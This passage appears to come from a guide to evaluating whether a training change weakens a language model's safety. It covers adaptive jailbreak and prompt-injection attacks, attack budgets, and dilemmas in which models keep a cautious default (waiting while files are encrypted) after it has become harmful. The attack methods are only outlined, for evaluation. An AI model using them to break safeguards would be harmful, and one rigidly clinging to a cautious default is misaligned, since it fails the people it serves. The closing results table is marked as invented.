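Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed only if both models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the best case, where the new model fails on every prompt the old one failed on and an equal number of others, about 78,000 prompts are enough. If failures are rare random answers scattered across many prompts, the models will seldom fail on the same prompt, and pairing will barely reduce the number.

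Knowing which kind of prompt to test saves far more sampling. An overall rise in failures from 0.01% to 0.02% could come entirely from one kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of use, if its failure rate rises from 10% to 20%. About 200 answers to prompts of that kind would be enough to detect the change. This is the main practical reason to build a test from the removed examples. When the developer doesn't know which kind of prompt to test, importance sampling and forecasts can reduce the number of answers needed.

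### Attacks adapted to each model

A fixed set of attack prompts takes few resources to run, is easy to repeat, and allows paired tests. It helps check whether a model still resists known attacks, but it gives little evidence about new ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, including some that train the model. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defenses that rely on the wording of the prompt, while an adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

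To test a training change, the developer should run the same attack method separately on the old and new models and let it adjust to each model's responses. Using only attacks developed against the old model would favor the new one.

A stronger attack reversed the verdict on one method of reweighting. Adversarial training teaches an image classifier with images that have been slightly altered to fool it. In 2021, a reweighted version gave more influence to images near the boundary between classes and less to those far from it, and it appeared more robust than the plain version. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that the reweighting had mainly made it harder for the standard attack to work out how to alter an image. They adjusted the attack to correct for this. The table gives accuracy on altered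 CIFAR-10 images:

| Training method | Standard attack | Adjusted attack | Lowest accuracy under four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.7% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Reweighted version | 53.8% | 43.9% | 43.3% |

Running the standard attack for ten times as many steps barely changed the reweighted model's result, so more effort with the same attack would not have revealed the problem. The adjusted attack was weaker than the standard one against the plain model. A fair comparison therefore uses each model's lowest accuracy under the same set of attacks.

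This method gives difficult images more weight, which is the opposite of loss truncation, and it was tested on image classification. The result is still a good reason to distrust a robustness gain that appears under only one attack.

### Equal budgets and success curves

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, so both models need to be tested with the same number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently, 10% of the time against the old model and 5% against the new one. Ten attempts on the old model have a 65% chance of at least one success, and 20 attempts on the new model have a 64% chance. The models would look about equally safe only because the new one faced twice as many attempts.

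*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sets different query limits for the attacks it tests, such as 5 and 80, and adopts rules to keep comparisons fair. Attacks given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of computation. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the base version of Tulu 3, a family of models with 8 billion parameters, an attack that optimizes a string of characters needed 6.4 times as much computation as a template attack to succeed on half of the requests.

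They recommend plotting success against computation. In their comparison of Qwen3-4B with its safety-trained version, success rates after ten steps were:

| Attack | Original | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized string (GCG) | 36% | 67% |
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 98% | 75% |
| Stock templates | 86% | 83% |

Under the rewriting attack, the original model was safer at small budgets and the safety-trained one at larger budgets, so a test at a single budget could have supported either conclusion. Repeated sampling without an attack can also reverse which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 answers per query.

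An attacker who used whichever attack worked best overall would have succeeded 98% of the time on the original Qwen3-4B and 83% on the safety-trained version. By that standard, the safety training helped, despite the result for the optimized string. The optimized-string attack also normally runs for 500 steps, as Nasr and colleagues note, so ten steps show little about how well it could eventually work.

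Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated each attack with ten random seeds, but they tested released models without retraining them, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. This limitation also applies to their Tulu 3 results, where the rewriting attack succeeded 42% of the time after SFT, 75% after DPO and 79% after the final RL stage. The rise is large enough to justify testing after every stage, but these figures alone can't show which part of the training caused it.

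Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample resources because they want to know whether a defense works at all. Such an attacker may be less useful for comparing two models, since both may fail nearly every time. Plotting attack success against the attacker's effort can still show whether the new model takes more effort to break.

### Situations where the usual safe action is harmful

A training change can also make a model apply a safety rule too rigidly. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, describe a scenario where a background process writes heavily to a company's file server during a scheduled job. The cautious choice is to log the activity and wait. An update then shows that the process is rapidly encrypting thousands of files, so waiting becomes harmful and the right choice is to stop the process.

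In the main test, 12 models answered 351 multiple-choice dilemmas, each with and without an update that changed the right answer. Brittleness here means the share of a model's initially correct answers that it keeps after the update makes them wrong. In the 125 dilemmas about competing claims on a limited resource, all 12 models scored above 90% before the update, but their brittleness ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

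Llama-3.1-8B was an outlier, since the next highest figure was 51.6%. Choi and Kwon attribute many of its failures to limited ability. Even without Llama-3.1-8B, the range is wide for models that scored so similarly on the original dilemmas. Across all three categories of dilemma, average brittleness was 32.4%, about twice the 15.1% on commonsense questions with similar updates.

A model may have good reason to distrust an update about the situation, because attackers also make false claims about it. In 14 of the 21 failures that Choi and Kwon analyzed from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model treated the update as fabricated or manipulative. They warn that training a model to accept updates more readily could make it easier to manipulate. A developer should therefore test the model on false updates as well as true ones.

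The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show that data filtering causes brittleness. A filter that deleted unusual exceptions could plausibly raise a model's score on the original dilemmas while making it more brittle. Running all three models on both versions of each dilemma would test this.

The judge also needs to see the current situation. In a separate set of 24 scenarios, safety checks given only the chosen action caught none of the harmful choices, such as waiting while files were encrypted. A judge that was also given the current situation caught all 24.

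### What system cards from 2026 disclose

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The two cards from September 2026 already include some of the measures described here. For its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI used attackers that were not used in training, and it reports how often GPT-6 Astra resists every attack as the number of attempts grows. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page to redirect the model, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that a test with no failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable.

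In one cybersecurity test, Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls per session and runs it eight times on each model. Anthropic reports error margins for most of its results on harmful requests, and some are wide. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 points) and Opus 5 did so 69% of the time (±9 points), so the test couldn't rule out a large decline.

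The headline rate for harmful requests pools all 16 policy areas and seven languages, although the card gives separate results for several sensitive topics. Separate results can show a decline that a pooled rate hides. In a card for the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, Anthropic reported that the model was generally similar to its predecessors but worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

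Both companies also hired outside testers, whereas none of the ten alignment papers that Navaie coded cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim. But system cards compare successive releases, which differ in many ways, so they can't show whether a particular filter made rare cases worse.

### A test plan for one data filter

Suppose a developer wants to test the earlier filter, which removed 9,620 of 100,000 examples, and all the rare valid ones are refusals of harmful requests. The plan could be:

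1. Before training, set the limits. Compared with random deletion, the filter may raise harmful answers to rare prompts by at most 5 points and over-refusal by at most 2.
2. Set aside 2,000 of the removed examples at random. Reviewers should find about 290 rare valid ones, 770 other valid ones and 940 with wrong labels.
3. Have the reviewers read another 1,000 removed examples, which stay in the training pool, and write a new prompt for each rare valid one. This adds about 145 prompts, for a total of 435.
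4. Build three training sets from the other 98,000 examples: all of them, the 90,380 that pass the filter, and a random 90,380. Train five models on each.
5. Have all 15 models answer each rare prompt 50 times. Also have them answer 2,000 common harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones ten times each. This takes about 776,000 answers.
6. Run the same set of adaptive attacks on every model, with up to 50 attempts per request, and plot success against attempts.

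The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Measure | All data | Random deletion | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, common prompts | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Harmful answers, rare prompts | 12% | 13% | 25% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Requests broken within 50 attempts | 40% | 41% | 58% |

If rare prompts made up 1% of harmful requests, the filter would cut the overall rate of harmful answers from 2.1% to 1.4%. But on rare prompts, the rate is 12 points higher than with random deletion. If the standard deviation is 20 points for changes on individual prompts and 2 points for training runs, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 8.5 to 15.5 points. This is entirely above the 5-point limit, so the developer should reject the filter in its current form.

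The reviewers' notes would show which kinds of refusal it had removed. The developer could restore valid examples of those kinds from the training pool and retrain the models. Because the 435 prompts would have guided that repair, the reviewers would need to write new prompts for the next test.
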